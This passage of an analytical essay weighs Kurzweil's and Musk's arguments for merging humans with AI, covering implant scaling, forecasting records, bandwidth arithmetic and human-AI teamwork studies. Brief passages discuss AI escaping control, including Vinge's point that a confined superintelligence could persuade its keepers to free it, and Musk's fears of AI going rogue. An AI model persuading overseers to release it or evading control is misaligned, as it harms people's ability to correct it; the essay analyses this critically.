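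| Neurons recorded with electrodes, Stevenson's reanalysis (xcorr) | 4.5 to 5.6 years | about 12 to 22 times |
| Neurons recorded with electrodes, 2011 estimate (Musacchio) | 7.4 years | about 6.5 times |

Optical recording has the growth rate closest to computing's, but it is the least relevant to people. The largest optical recordings, of about a million neurons, come from mice with added genes, usually with their heads held still. Brain tissue scatters light, and most of these recordings are too slow to detect single pulses. Human implants have improved at about the same pace as other electrodes. The first person in the BrainGate trial, in 2004, had 96 electrodes in his brain, and Noland Arbaugh received 1,024 twenty years later. That is one doubling about every six years, though two devices are too few to establish a trend.

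Going from 1,024 neurons to all 16 billion in the human cortex would take about 24 doublings. That would take 32 years at the pace of computing, 86 years at the fastest estimate for electrodes, and 177 years at the 2011 rate. These figures assume one neuron per electrode, which Norman, the Merge Labs co-founder, considers about right on average. He has a reason to stress how slowly electrodes scale, since his company is pursuing ultrasound instead. A useful connection might need far fewer than 16 billion neurons. If the growth in electrodes keeps speeding up as in xcorr's model, researchers could record a million neurons by 2045. That is one in every 16,000 neurons of the cortex, and nobody knows whether it would be enough.

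Kurzweil's theory helps to explain the difference in speed. His law covers only information technologies, and he objects when critics apply it to products such as razors. Computing keeps getting past physical limits because handling a bit takes almost no matter or energy. But an electrode has to displace tissue to sit beside a living cell, and light strong enough to reach deep neurons can heat and damage them. So the law applies to an implant's computing, but not to its physical interface with the brain. Kurzweil doesn't expect everything connected with computers to improve at the same speed either. In 2005 he estimated that the productivity of software developers took about six years to double.

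He could reply that a new method will take over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. That may happen, and the optical figures show that a new method can grow faster than an old one. But the fastest growth Kording and colleagues describe is in imaging dead tissue, which researchers can preserve, slice and process in parallel. This could eventually help someone who wanted to copy a brain, but merging with AI requires a living one.

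Recording more neurons may also bring less benefit than the word "doubling" suggests. Stevenson and Kording tested how well software could predict one neuron's pulses from the activity of the others. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so each doubling added about the same small amount. The result applies to recordings that miss most of a neuron's inputs, and predicting pulses isn't the same as running an interface. But if interfaces behave similarly, exponential growth in the number of recorded neurons would bring only steady improvement for the user. All of these figures concern reading from the brain, while merger would also require writing to it, for which there is no comparable data series.

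### Kurzweil's record as a forecaster

Kurzweil can also point to his forecasting record. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He counted the first two groups as correct, for a score of 86 percent.

He called a prediction "essentially correct" if it was only a few years from coming true, which he thought fair because he had made his forecasts by decade. Some of his other judgments were also generous. He counted his prediction that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry as true partly because people pinned iPod nanos to their blouses. He had better evidence for his prediction of phones that translate speech, since several translation apps came out during 2009.

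In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, divided Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and had volunteers rate them as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Of the ratings from nine volunteers he recruited directly, 42 percent were true or weakly true and 46 percent were false or weakly false. For a second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, the corresponding figures were 30 and 57 percent. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very bad at grading himself.

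Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the forecasts for 2019, using 105 statements and 34 volunteers. About 24 percent of the ratings were true or weakly true, and about 65 percent were false or weakly false. The volunteers unanimously rejected five statements, all about virtual reality, such as a forecast that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available. They gave the highest accuracy rating to the statement that the human underclass would still be an issue.

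These percentages are rough because each statement counted equally, whether it was a forecast that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel or the much safer remark that most local roads would still be conventional. There is also no good way to estimate what score guessing would have produced. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* criticized the forecasts for being hard to score. Still, the graders had less reason than Kurzweil to be generous, and a third to two-fifths right is a decent result for ten-year forecasts as specific as many of these were.

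The kinds of forecasts that failed matter more here than the number that failed. A reader commenting on Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology, and did much better with software. His AI forecasts have been accurate. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. He predicted live captions and everyday machine translation for 2019, and both arrived close to that date. His date for human-level AI was once an outlier but no longer is.

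Kurzweil's forecast about implants has been much less accurate. According to *'Human' machines*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of his 1999 book, he expected most people in the 2020s to have neural implants that improved their senses, memory and thinking. Three years before the end of the decade, about 75 people have command implants, all for medical reasons. In his 2024 book, he expects that at some point in the coming decade, simple brain-computer interfaces will affect daily life about as much as smartphones do.

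The gap between human-level AI and merger will probably be longer than the six years he allows, because the AI has come roughly on time and the implants haven't. Some of his defenders say that he is right about what will happen and merely early. The Singularity would move from 2045 to 2055 if everything arrives ten years late, or to 2091 if everything takes twice as long as he thought in 1999. Neither correction fits his record, because both assume that the AI is late too.

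### Technologies that societies have held back

Kurzweil doesn't expect regulation to make much difference. In *The Singularity Is Near* he compares controversies like the one over stem cells to stones in a stream, with progress rushing around them. The history of stem cell research mostly supports him. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal money for research on cells from human embryos. Three years later California's voters approved $3 billion for such research, and by 2007 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto had turned human skin cells into cells with much the same abilities as embryonic stem cells, without using embryos.

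Human reproductive cloning is the best example on the other side. Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in 1996, and Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody is known to have cloned a person. Dozens of countries forbid it. Law can't be the whole explanation, because the United States has no federal ban and no known cases either. Cloning is also unsafe, since Dolly was the only lamb to come from 277 attempts, and few people want it when other fertility treatments can give them a child.

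So a society can leave a technology unused for decades without a collapse or a world dictatorship, which is a real problem for the view that people will build whatever they can. But cloning is only partly comparable to merger. A law can clearly define a cloned baby, while merger would happen gradually, and a legislature would have to decide how much of it to forbid. Cloning also gives no country an advantage over its rivals, whereas merger might, and governments have cheated when they saw a military advantage. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history.

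Bans also have trouble stopping individuals. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, despite a broad scientific consensus that it was too early to try. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Cases like his make it plausible that someone will eventually merge with AI if a small team can do it, but not that everyone will.

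Some technologies fail without anyone forbidding them. Concorde flew passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, and no airline has done so since, because too few people would pay for it. Merger could fail for the same reason. People can already give an AI a hard problem through a screen, and each improvement in AI makes this option better without an implant. It is hard to know how much more people would pay, or risk, to receive the answer as a thought.

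### The rules so far, and the medical route

No country has banned merger with AI, and few have laws that mention anything like it. In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted the nonbinding Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, the first global standard for the field. It asks governments to protect the privacy of people's thoughts and to require informed consent. It advises against non-medical use in children, whose brains are still developing, and warns against employers using the technology to monitor workers. It urges caution about enhancing healthy adults but doesn't ask for a ban.

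The binding laws deal mainly with data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it, and in 2024 Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data. Rules on medical devices are a bigger obstacle. A regulator like the FDA weighs a device's benefits against its risks, and since a healthy person has no illness to treat, the other benefits would have to be large. The European Union puts non-medical equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull in its highest risk class. All of this could slow merger down but doesn't rule it out. It's close to what Kurzweil has always recommended, guiding the technology rather than banning it.

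People who expect merger can reasonably answer calls for restraint by saying that medicine will produce the devices anyway and enhancement will follow. Hardly anyone would vote to take away the brain implant that lets Casey Harrell speak. Medical uses have driven the field from the start. *Silicon Valley new focus on brain computer interface*, a 2018 review, traces its growth through cochlear implants for deaf patients and electrodes that helped blind patients recognize simple objects. Medical demand has even brought brain implants back after a public backlash. In the 1960s the physiologist José Delgado stopped a charging bull by sending a radio signal to an electrode in its brain, and by the 1970s critics were warning of mind control. Interest faded, but from the late 1980s surgeons again implanted stimulating electrodes in people's brains, this time to calm tremors, and few objected.

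The step from treatment to enhancement also has precedents. Surgeons developed much of modern plastic surgery for soldiers with facial injuries, and students without a diagnosis take drugs meant for attention disorders. Implants could legally take the same step, because once the FDA has approved a device, American doctors can generally use it for purposes the agency hasn't reviewed, although the maker can't advertise it for those purposes.

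But the most successful neural implant so far, the cochlear implant, hasn't spread from patients to healthy people. More than a million people have received one, but people with good hearing don't ask for them because the sound is worse than what they already have. Neuralink's implant is likewise worse than a mouse for anyone who can use one. Treatments spread to healthy people when they offer something healthy people lack, at a risk they will accept. Face-lifts and pills can do that, but no brain implant does yet.

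Many people also dislike the idea. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2022, 56 percent of American adults thought widespread use of brain chips to process information faster would be bad for society, and 13 percent thought it would be good. In *We Are the Borg*, a review of Kurzweil's 2024 book in The American Scholar, Sam Kean doubted that people would overcome their squeamishness by the late 2030s, particularly about billions of nanobots traveling through the blood to the brain. Such attitudes can change quickly once a product works. In vitro fertilization horrified many people before 1978 and is now routine.

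Medical development is very likely to produce better implants, and fairly likely to lead to some healthy people having them eventually. Most people would follow only if someone invented a device that needs no surgery and does much more than a phone. Merge Labs and Subsense are trying to build one. They may succeed, but neither the trends nor Kurzweil's record makes that inevitable.

### From "will happen" to "is good"

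Even if merger were certain, that wouldn't make it good. Aging has been certain for everyone so far, and Kurzweil has spent decades trying to defeat it. He plainly doesn't think people should welcome something just because nature has always worked that way.

Kurzweil's six epochs encourage the thought that what comes next is better, since "the next stage" sounds like an advance. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that what ought to be doesn't follow from what is the case alone. An argument from one to the other needs at least one premise about value. Kurzweil's premise is that more intelligence, knowledge and beauty are better than less. That may be true, but then his argument rests on this premise, and the 13.8 billion years of history add no support for it.

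Biologists disagree about whether evolution has a direction. Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that life began about as simple as it could be, so random change had room to spread only toward greater complexity. The most complex organisms would then become more complex over time even if nothing favored complexity. Simon Conway Morris gave more weight to how often similar traits have evolved independently. Camera-like eyes evolved separately in vertebrates and octopuses, as did large brains in apes and dolphins, so he thought something like human intelligence was bound to appear.

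Even if Conway Morris is right that evolution has a direction of sorts, it doesn't follow that what comes later is better. Natural selection favors whatever leaves more descendants, including wasps whose young eat caterpillars alive from the inside, which Darwin found hard to reconcile with a kind creator. Darwin's ally Thomas Henry Huxley argued in an 1893 lecture that society makes ethical progress by resisting the process that made us rather than imitating it. His grandson Julian Huxley, also a biologist, thought that evolution did show progress and that humans should carry it further. In 1957 he popularized the name "transhumanism" for this idea, which Kurzweil shares.

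Evolution offers one precedent for merger. Well over a billion years ago, a cell took in a bacterium and both survived. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria that supply our cells with energy. The partnership was a huge success by evolution's standards, since every animal and plant descends from it. But mitochondria have lost nearly all of their original genes and can't live on their own, so whether the example supports merger depends on which partner humans would be.

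A better argument from the past is that if technology has usually made life better, there is some reason to expect it to do so again. Kurzweil notes that life expectancy has risen from about 37 two hundred years ago to close to 80 now, and that extreme poverty has fallen sharply. This evidence deserves weight, but much of the improvement came from clean water, vaccines and antibiotics, which did not change people's brains.

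Kurzweil also gives reasons for merging that don't depend on any trend: better health, longer life and wider experience. Health and longer life need little defense, and he expects medicine to have largely overcome disease and aging by the end of the 2030s. Kean thinks this is much too soon, because researchers must still test drugs on living bodies, however quickly computers design them. Even if Kurzweil is right about the date, people could have better health and longer lives without merging, unless living longer means surviving as an uploaded copy.

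Wider experience is the only reason that calls for merger, and it fits Kurzweil's underlying view of ethics. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that consciousness is precious and that other things matter only through their effect on conscious beings. By that standard, merger is good if the lives of merged people are good, and the doubling time of a technology can't show whether they will be. Kurzweil admits that nobody can confidently say what life will be like after the Singularity.

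It is hard to judge whether merger is inevitable, partly because people may value the difficulty that technology removes. Kurzweil wonders whether people will still climb Mount Everest once virtual reality can give them the view and the wind, or whether the danger was part of the attraction. Kean replies that the danger was at least half of it, and the struggle was the rest. Extra layers of cortex would raise the same question about thinking. A mathematician who could see at once why a theorem is true would no longer spend months working it out. Some mathematicians would gladly accept that, and others would feel they had lost the part they loved.

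## The case for merger as a defense against AI

People who advocate merger as a defense only have to show that it would protect people better than the alternatives, not that it is inevitable or enjoyable. Musk made this argument famous, but it long predates Neuralink.

### Vinge, Warwick and Hawking

Vernor Vinge came close to making this case in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He argued that competition would drive people to create superhuman intelligence whatever their governments thought, because if one country banned an advance in automation, another would get it first. He also didn't think anyone could safely confine such a machine. If you were confined to your house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, he wrote, within a few years you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free.

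Vinge therefore also considered intelligence amplification, which meant making people more intelligent through networks, better interfaces and eventually direct links to the brain. He had hoped to conclude that this was clearly safer, but by the end of the paper he was sure only that it deserved consideration and might give people more options. One of his reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals could create a "rather sinister elite". Vinge added that evolution has left humans with a deadly attitude to competition, so a machine built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced person. Most people who want merger for safety assume instead that a partly human mind is safer than a fully artificial one.

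Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, was much more confident. In August 1998 he began a nine-day experiment with an electronic capsule under the skin of his arm. When sensors in his building detected it, doors opened and lights came on. In Salon's *Professor cyborg* (1999), he predicted that computers would match human brains in 20 to 30 years, which now looks like a good forecast. He called connecting the two "a race against time". In 2002 he linked the nerves of his forearm to a computer in New York, and a robotic hand in Reading closed when he closed his own, according to Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters*.

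Warwick also told Salon that linking a brain to a computer changes a person's values and judgment. His implanted capsule, which opened doors, is no evidence for this. But if he was right, his argument has a problem, because the link might change the people he hoped to protect.

Stephen Hawking said that people urgently needed "direct connections to the brain", so that computers would add to human intelligence and not oppose it. He thought genetic engineering could improve the human race, but only slowly, because each change would take about 18 years to show its effect, while computers were doubling their speed and memory every 18 months. In September 2001 several newspapers misreported him as urging humans to change their DNA to stay ahead of computers. Angelica (2001), in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, blamed a German magazine interview whose text had been translated from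 English into German and back. She wrote for Kurzweil's website, which had asked Hawking for his original words. Highfield (2001), in *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything*, printed almost exactly the same answer in the Daily Telegraph a month later.

Kurzweil agreed with Hawking about linking brains and computers, but he favored it as progress rather than as a defense against AI. A mailing-list post by Molloy (2001) quotes him as calling such a link "reasonable, desirable and inevitable".

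Neither Warwick nor Hawking explained why a computer connected to a brain would take that brain's side.

### Musk's statements from 2016 to 2024

Musk explained his reasoning in pieces over several years. At the Code Conference in 2016, he said that he didn't love the idea of being a house cat to AI and suggested adding a "third, digital layer" to the brain, according to Business Insider. In February 2017, he told an audience in Dubai that merging was mostly a matter of bandwidth, "particularly output". He said that a fast enough interface "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem" (Fortune, 2017).

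He gave his fullest account that spring, in interviews with the blogger Tim Urban for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. He said AI was going to far surpass human intelligence, and then a small group might monopolize it, or it might go rogue. People communicate so slowly, he argued, that AI would become separate from them, and the more separate it became, the more likely it would be to turn on them. He thought a fast link would prevent this by making the AI part of the person. Musk compared it to the way the cortex works with the limbic system, a set of older brain structures involved in emotion and basic drives.

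Urban compared a merged person's AI layer to the limbic system. Nobody says "my limbic system is hungry", and a merged person whose AI layer solved a problem would say "I got it". He found this convincing one night but couldn't explain it to a friend the next day. On April 23, 2017, Musk tweeted that the aim was "to avoid AI becoming other", according to Fortune.

Merger wasn't Elon Musk's first choice. In 2015 he told Tim Urban that people shouldn't build superintelligent AI at all. Two years later he thought his warnings had achieved nothing and that he would have to help develop it in a good way.

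In Axios' *Elon Musk* (2018), Musk also gave merger a political purpose. He hoped that symbiosis with AI would bring a "democratization of intelligence", so that governments and large corporations wouldn't have a monopoly on it. He had told Urban much the same about AI in general, saying that superpowers were fine if everybody had them, but not if there was only one Superman and he had Hitler's personality.

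At a Neuralink presentation in July 2019, Musk said that AI would leave humans behind even if it was benign. With a high-bandwidth interface, he said, people could "go along for the ride" and would have "the option of merging with AI", according to The Rooster; KQED also reported the second remark. According to Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI*, he said that evening that the company aimed to cure important diseases and, ultimately, to secure humanity's future "relative to AI".

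By August 2024, slow human output had become the center of Elon Musk's argument for merger. Musk Wiki's *Lex Fridman #438 (2024)* quotes him telling the podcaster Lex Fridman that the average person puts out less than one bit per second over a day. He said that for an AI communicating at terabits per second, dealing with a human would be "like talking to a tree". Fortune (2024) adds that he expected the AI to get "bored" while it waited. He told Fridman that if human output became dramatically faster, people could better align AI with their "collective human will".

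Musk is usually more careful than the headlines, which often have him saying that humans must merge with machines. He says an interface "maybe" solves the problem, or gives people an "option". When Urban asked whether a brain interface would be enough, given how much faster computers think, Musk replied that more bandwidth wouldn't solve everything but was "directionally correct". The main exception is a remark in the same interviews that people will have to choose between merging and being something like a pet, though he added that life as a house cat would be a good outcome.

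### The argument premise by premise

Put together from these statements, the argument goes like this:

1. AI will far surpass unaided humans, and nobody is going to stop it.
2. Even harmless AI will leave unaided humans behind, and harmful AI could do much worse.
3. What mainly separates people from AI is how slowly they communicate, above all how slowly they get information out.
4. A much faster link would keep AI tied to human will.
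5. So people should build the link, and superintelligence shouldn't get too far ahead of it.

The claim that AI will surpass humans has held up well. Musk told Urban in 2017 that AI had beaten the best human players at Go but couldn't yet win at more open-ended games such as Dota 2. He predicted that it would, and two years later an OpenAI system beat the Dota 2 world champions. Few people would now find the broader claim strange.

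The whole argument also depends on the other half of premise 1, that AI can't be stopped, which gets less attention. Merger is a fallback for people who have given up on stopping AI, since there would be much less to defend against if governments halted or greatly slowed its development. Vinge argued that they couldn't, because the advantages of automation are too valuable for competitors to give up. That is a serious reason, but it's a judgment about politics, and implant companies have no special knowledge of politics.

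Premise 2 covers very different futures. Musk's house cat is comfortable and well fed but has no say in how the household runs. In his other, bleaker comparison, he told Axios that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed gorillas and chimpanzees into small corners of the world. Humans did this by clearing forests for land, not just by being smarter. The comparison therefore shows what can happen when a more intelligent species has conflicting goals, but not that harmless AI would be bad for people.

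If AI is harmless, being less capable than it may not be so terrible. Most people already live among others who are far better at mathematics, medicine or chess. Losing an income or a vote could make this worse, but societies could try to protect both without brain implants. Some people would still mind that no human was doing the most important thinking, so for them premise 2 holds even in the best case.

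### Keeping up and keeping control

In his Dubai remark, Musk mentioned a usefulness problem and a control problem, and hoped that one device would solve both. But the problems are different. To stay useful, people would have to understand what the most capable minds are doing and still contribute to it, while to keep control, they would need AI to do what they want. Control doesn't always require equal ability, since a patient can decide whether an operation goes ahead without being able to perform it. Equal ability doesn't guarantee control either, since two equally good chess players have no say over each other's moves.

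His statements alternate between these aims. The house cat comparison and the 2019 remark about benign AI are mostly about keeping up, since going along for the ride doesn't necessarily mean having control. The tweet about AI "becoming other" and the hope of aligning AI with human will are about control. The "democratization of intelligence" is also about control, but there the danger comes from other people.

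When Fridman asked in their interview what use humans would be to a superintelligence, Musk suggested that they might serve as "a source of will", meaning that people would stay useful because they want things. This works only if the AI has no strong goals of its own or already cares about human ones. An AI with harmful goals, the kind that makes a defense necessary, would not need humans to supply a will.

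Keeping up with AI and controlling it also call for different devices. Keeping up depends mostly on getting information into people and helping them understand it, while control depends on getting their wishes out to an AI that acts on them. Musk stresses output, so his bandwidth premise fits control much better than keeping up. Bandwidth alone, however, would not ensure that AI followed those wishes.

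### Ten bits per second against a trillion

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In Dubai, Musk said people type on a phone at about 10 bits per second, while computers communicate with each other at about a trillion, according to TechSpot. ITPro's *Elon Musk* reported the lower figure as the speed at which humans *process* information. That much bigger claim would undermine his argument, because a faster way to output information would help little if people processed it that slowly.

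His figure for typing is easy to check. The rate in bits per second is

*R* = (*w* × 5 / 60) × *h*

where *w* is the typing speed in words per minute, 5 is the usual number of characters counted per word, and *h* is the number of bits in each character. If all 26 letters were equally likely at every point, *h* would be about 4.7. Real English is much more predictable, since a *q* nearly always comes before a *u* and many words are easy to guess from the previous ones. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* gives a range of 1.0 to 1.5 bits per letter and cites an estimate of 1.3.

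A skilled typist working at 120 words per minute types 10 characters per second, or 13 bits per second. An ordinary person typing on a phone at 38 words per minute produces only about 4, and would have to type about 92 words per minute to reach Musk's 10 bits per second. His number is therefore the right order of magnitude and, if anything, too high.

The same formula gives rough figures for other ways of communicating, including brain implants:

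| Channel | Typical or reported speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting implant (2021) | 90 characters a minute | about 2 |
| Typing on a phone | 38 words a minute | about 4 |
| Speech implants (2023) | 62 to 78 words a minute | about 7 to 8 |
| Skilled typing | 120 words a minute | about 13 |
| Conversation | 150 words a minute | about 16 |
| Silent reading | 240 words a minute | about 26 |
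| Language model at 100 tokens a second | about 400 characters a second | about 520 |

The figures for the implants don't account for errors, and those for speech leave out tone of voice. Cursor control needs a different measure because it produces no text. Neuralink counts how many squares on a grid the user clicks correctly per second, with more credit for a finer grid. In 2024 it reported 8 bits per second for Noland Arbaugh, compared with about 10 for its own engineers using a mouse. By these measures, implants are approaching but don't exceed what people can do with healthy hands and mouths.

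Musk's trillion is harder to defend as a comparison, because his figure for people fits the information content of what they type, while his figure for computers is the raw capacity of a connection. People look much faster when measured by raw capacity. A standard digital phone line uses 64,000 bits per second to carry speech whose words contain about 16 bits of information per second. Computers also look much slower when measured by information content. A language model that writes 100 tokens (chunks of text averaging about four characters) per second puts out about 40 times as much as the skilled typist. That gap is large, and it grows when many copies of the model work at once or exchange data other than text, but it is still nowhere near the factor of a hundred billion that Musk's numbers imply.

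But if his numbers are right, a person sending 10 bits per second would need about 3,200 years to send what a computer sends in one second. An implant that made human output a thousand times faster would cut this to a little over three years. If the first delay is too long for an AI, the second probably is too. Any implant now planned would fall far short if people needed to match the computer's trillion bits per second. If they don't need to, the comparison with a tree gives them little reason to get one.

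The claim that people average less than one bit per second is roughly right. Someone who speaks a fairly typical 16,000 words a day produces about 104,000 bits, or 1.2 bits per second averaged over 24 hours. A quieter person would average less than one. But this average includes sleep, meals and time when a person has nothing to say. It measures how much people choose to communicate, which a faster channel wouldn't necessarily change.

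In the same interview, Musk predicted that within a year or two, someone with a Neuralink implant would outperform a professional video gamer because their reactions would be faster. He may well be right, since signals take time to travel from the brain to the hand. But a shorter delay doesn't mean more bandwidth, because a signal can arrive quickly and still carry very little information.

Musk's worry about slowness is more convincing when it rests on competition between companies instead of an AI's boredom. A company whose AI agents wait for a human to approve every step could easily lose business to one whose agents don't, and companies would then gradually stop requiring approval. Faster human output would do little to shorten the wait, because approving a step takes only one bit, which a person can send with a nod. Most of the time goes into reading the plan and judging whether it's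 good.

### Whether people have more to send

Musk assumes that people think much faster than they can type with their thumbs. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister concluded otherwise in "The unbearable slowness of being", published in *Neuron* in 2025. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that the two compared typing, movement, perception and memory by how much uncertainty about the outcome a person can remove each second. In typing, the choice of key counts because it changes the text, but how hard the key is pressed does not. Although these activities use very different senses and muscles, the rates tended to be around 10 bits per second, which is close to the claim ITPro had mistakenly attributed to Musk.

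Solving a Rubik's Cube blindfolded is a useful test because the solver first has to memorize the cube, which takes almost no movement, so slow hands can't be what limits the speed. A cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 possible positions, so identifying one takes about 65 bits (the base-2 logarithm of that number). One of the best solvers might study the cube for five and a half seconds before putting on the blindfold. That is about 12 bits per second, roughly the rate of a skilled typist.

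Zheng and Meister suggested, half-jokingly, that typing through a Neuralink with a huge number of channels might be about as fast as talking on the phone. By the table's figures, that would be about four times as fast as typing on a phone, an improvement people can already get by dictating.

Better implants would still be useful. Jiang separates three meanings of bandwidth: how much neural activity a device can record, how many different brain states software can recognize in the recording, and how fast a person can choose and confirm what they want to express. An increase in one needn't bring an equal increase in the next. In 2025 Paradromics reported more than 200 bits per second from an implant in sheep, but that figure measures how well the device could read the sheep's responses to tones, not how fast they could communicate. Reading even a slow message reliably may take a great many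 electrodes, because the relevant activity is noisy and spread across the brain. Going from one bit per second to ten makes an enormous difference for Casey Harrell, though a further increase to ten billion may not help anyone.

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in *Nature Neuroscience* that the brain works faster than Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits per second, which leaves out the constant fine control of the body. Someone turning a cube adjusts their grip and corrects their fingers many times a second without deciding to. The objection is fair for the brain as a whole, and it matters to anyone designing a robotic arm. It gives less support to Musk's argument, because those corrections aren't instructions a person would want to give an AI.

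He could more plausibly object that the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, and that a faster stream of plans and ideas might exist inside them without ever getting out. Jiang accepts that this is possible and unmeasured, but doubts that such a stream could run thousands of times faster than behavior. The main brain rhythms have similar frequencies in mammals whose brain volumes differ by a factor of thousands, perhaps because the muscles they control all work at similar speeds. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a rhythm's frequency doesn't measure how much a thought contains.

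Mental images seem to support the idea of a richer inner stream, though they may contain less than they seem to. A person can picture a street in a moment and then need several minutes to describe it. But people who imagine a tiger usually can't count its stripes, which suggests that they never filled them in. An implant that sent the image directly would save the time spent finding words, which could help an architect or a film director, but it is unclear how many bits it would save.

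An implant could also collect signals its user never meant to send, such as fatigue, alarm, or the sense that something has gone wrong. This would raise the data rate, and an AI that detected its user's alarm might stop in time. But much brain activity doesn't reflect what the person wants. A word may become active in the brain before a better one replaces it, and people prepare actions and then cancel them. Jiang argues that a decoded state becomes someone's expression only when they select and confirm it, so the need for confirmation would increasingly limit the speed of the link. An AI that acted on everything it could read would follow its user's impulses, which would undermine the aim of keeping it tied to their will.

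People also control a great deal with very little output. A short sentence can convey a lot to a listener who knows the speaker and the situation, and an AI that knew its user well could do a month's work from one. Slow output is therefore a weaker threat to control than Musk suggests, though the person still has to know what to ask for and be able to tell whether they got it.

That puts more weight on input, which Musk's argument mostly leaves aside. Vinge estimated in 1993 that a connection to the optic nerve could carry about a million bits per second, but he thought that adding a fast channel to the existing senses, without taking one over, would be vastly harder. His only suggestion was to experiment on animal embryos, whose brains could develop with the connection in place. A fast channel also doesn't guarantee understanding. Jiang points out that copying a pianist's brain activity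 into someone else wouldn't make them a pianist, because the skill depends on their own hands, hearing and years of correcting mistakes. Factual knowledge may be easier to write into a brain, a possibility Jiang leaves open. An implant that helped people follow an AI's reasoning would do more for either of Musk's aims than one that let them give orders faster, but nobody yet knows how to build it.

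## Whether merger would keep humans in control

A safe implant that carried information in both directions between a brain and an AI, as fast as either could use it, would resolve Musk's worry about bandwidth. It still wouldn't be obvious that the person controlled the AI. Supporters of merger make three different claims about control, often without separating them.

The boldest claim is that merging with AI is enough for people to keep control of it, whatever else happens. Musk came close to this when he said that a fast interface "maybe" solves the control problem. A second claim is that people will lose control without merger. *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, takes roughly this view. The essay says it is hard to imagine humans keeping their grasp on the world without new technologies, including "the accelerated fusion of man and machine". The most modest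 claim is that merger would improve the odds of keeping control, though people might lose control with it or keep control without it.

A critic can refute the first claim by showing just one likely way for merged people to lose control, and the second by showing one way for people to keep control without merging. Refuting the third requires comparing merger with what the same money and talent could achieve elsewhere.

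### How much the human part would add

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that brain implants are unlikely to produce superintelligence, because the main limit is the brain's own processing. The retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is highly adapted to interpreting them. More data would do little to improve a person's thinking unless engineers also upgraded the parts that interpret it, which make up most of the brain. But an artificial replacement for most of the brain would amount to a human-level AI, which would work just as well outside the skull. Bostrom also thought that healthy people could get most of the benefits of an implant, with far less risk, by using their eyes and fingers to operate an ordinary computer.

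A researcher interviewed for the University of Pennsylvania's *What are the main challenges in connecting brains to devices?* also thought that understanding and deciding, not reading and typing, slow people down.

Kurzweil's plan would add artificial layers to the brain that do their own processing. This answers Bostrom's objection that extra data is of little use unless the brain can process it, but not his objection that an AI capable of that processing would not need to be inside a skull. The layers would soon do most of the thinking, so the human part would matter only if it contributed something that the AI lacked.

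Experiments on people working with AI give some idea of whether it would. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. The measure was Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

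*g* = (average score together − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation

with a small correction for small samples. Compared with people alone, the combinations did better, with a *g* of 0.64. Compared with whichever of the two was better alone, they did worse, with a *g* of −0.23. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would rank at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's solo results.

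The average combines opposite results, and the difference matters a lot for superintelligence. When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and people advised by the AI 69 percent. On photographs of birds, people alone scored 81 percent, the AI again scored 73 percent, and the two together scored 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it.

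The AI in those experiments was mostly older than today's chatbots. In October 2026 the same three researchers published an update on generative AI, using AI agents to search for studies, read them and extract the data. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report that people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, from 420 papers) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. But their earlier analysis found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies. Results were better when people and AI divided the work, although this may reflect other differences between the experiments.

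Some combinations of humans and AI outperform either alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that mixed groups of doctors and AI systems were the most accurate in a comparison of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 realistic written cases. Doctors and AI tended to make different mistakes, which canceled out when the researchers combined their answers. This is good evidence that humans can still add something, but it is weaker support for merger. Mistakes cancel best when the two judgments are independent, and a link that made doctor and AI think alike would tend to give them the same mistakes.

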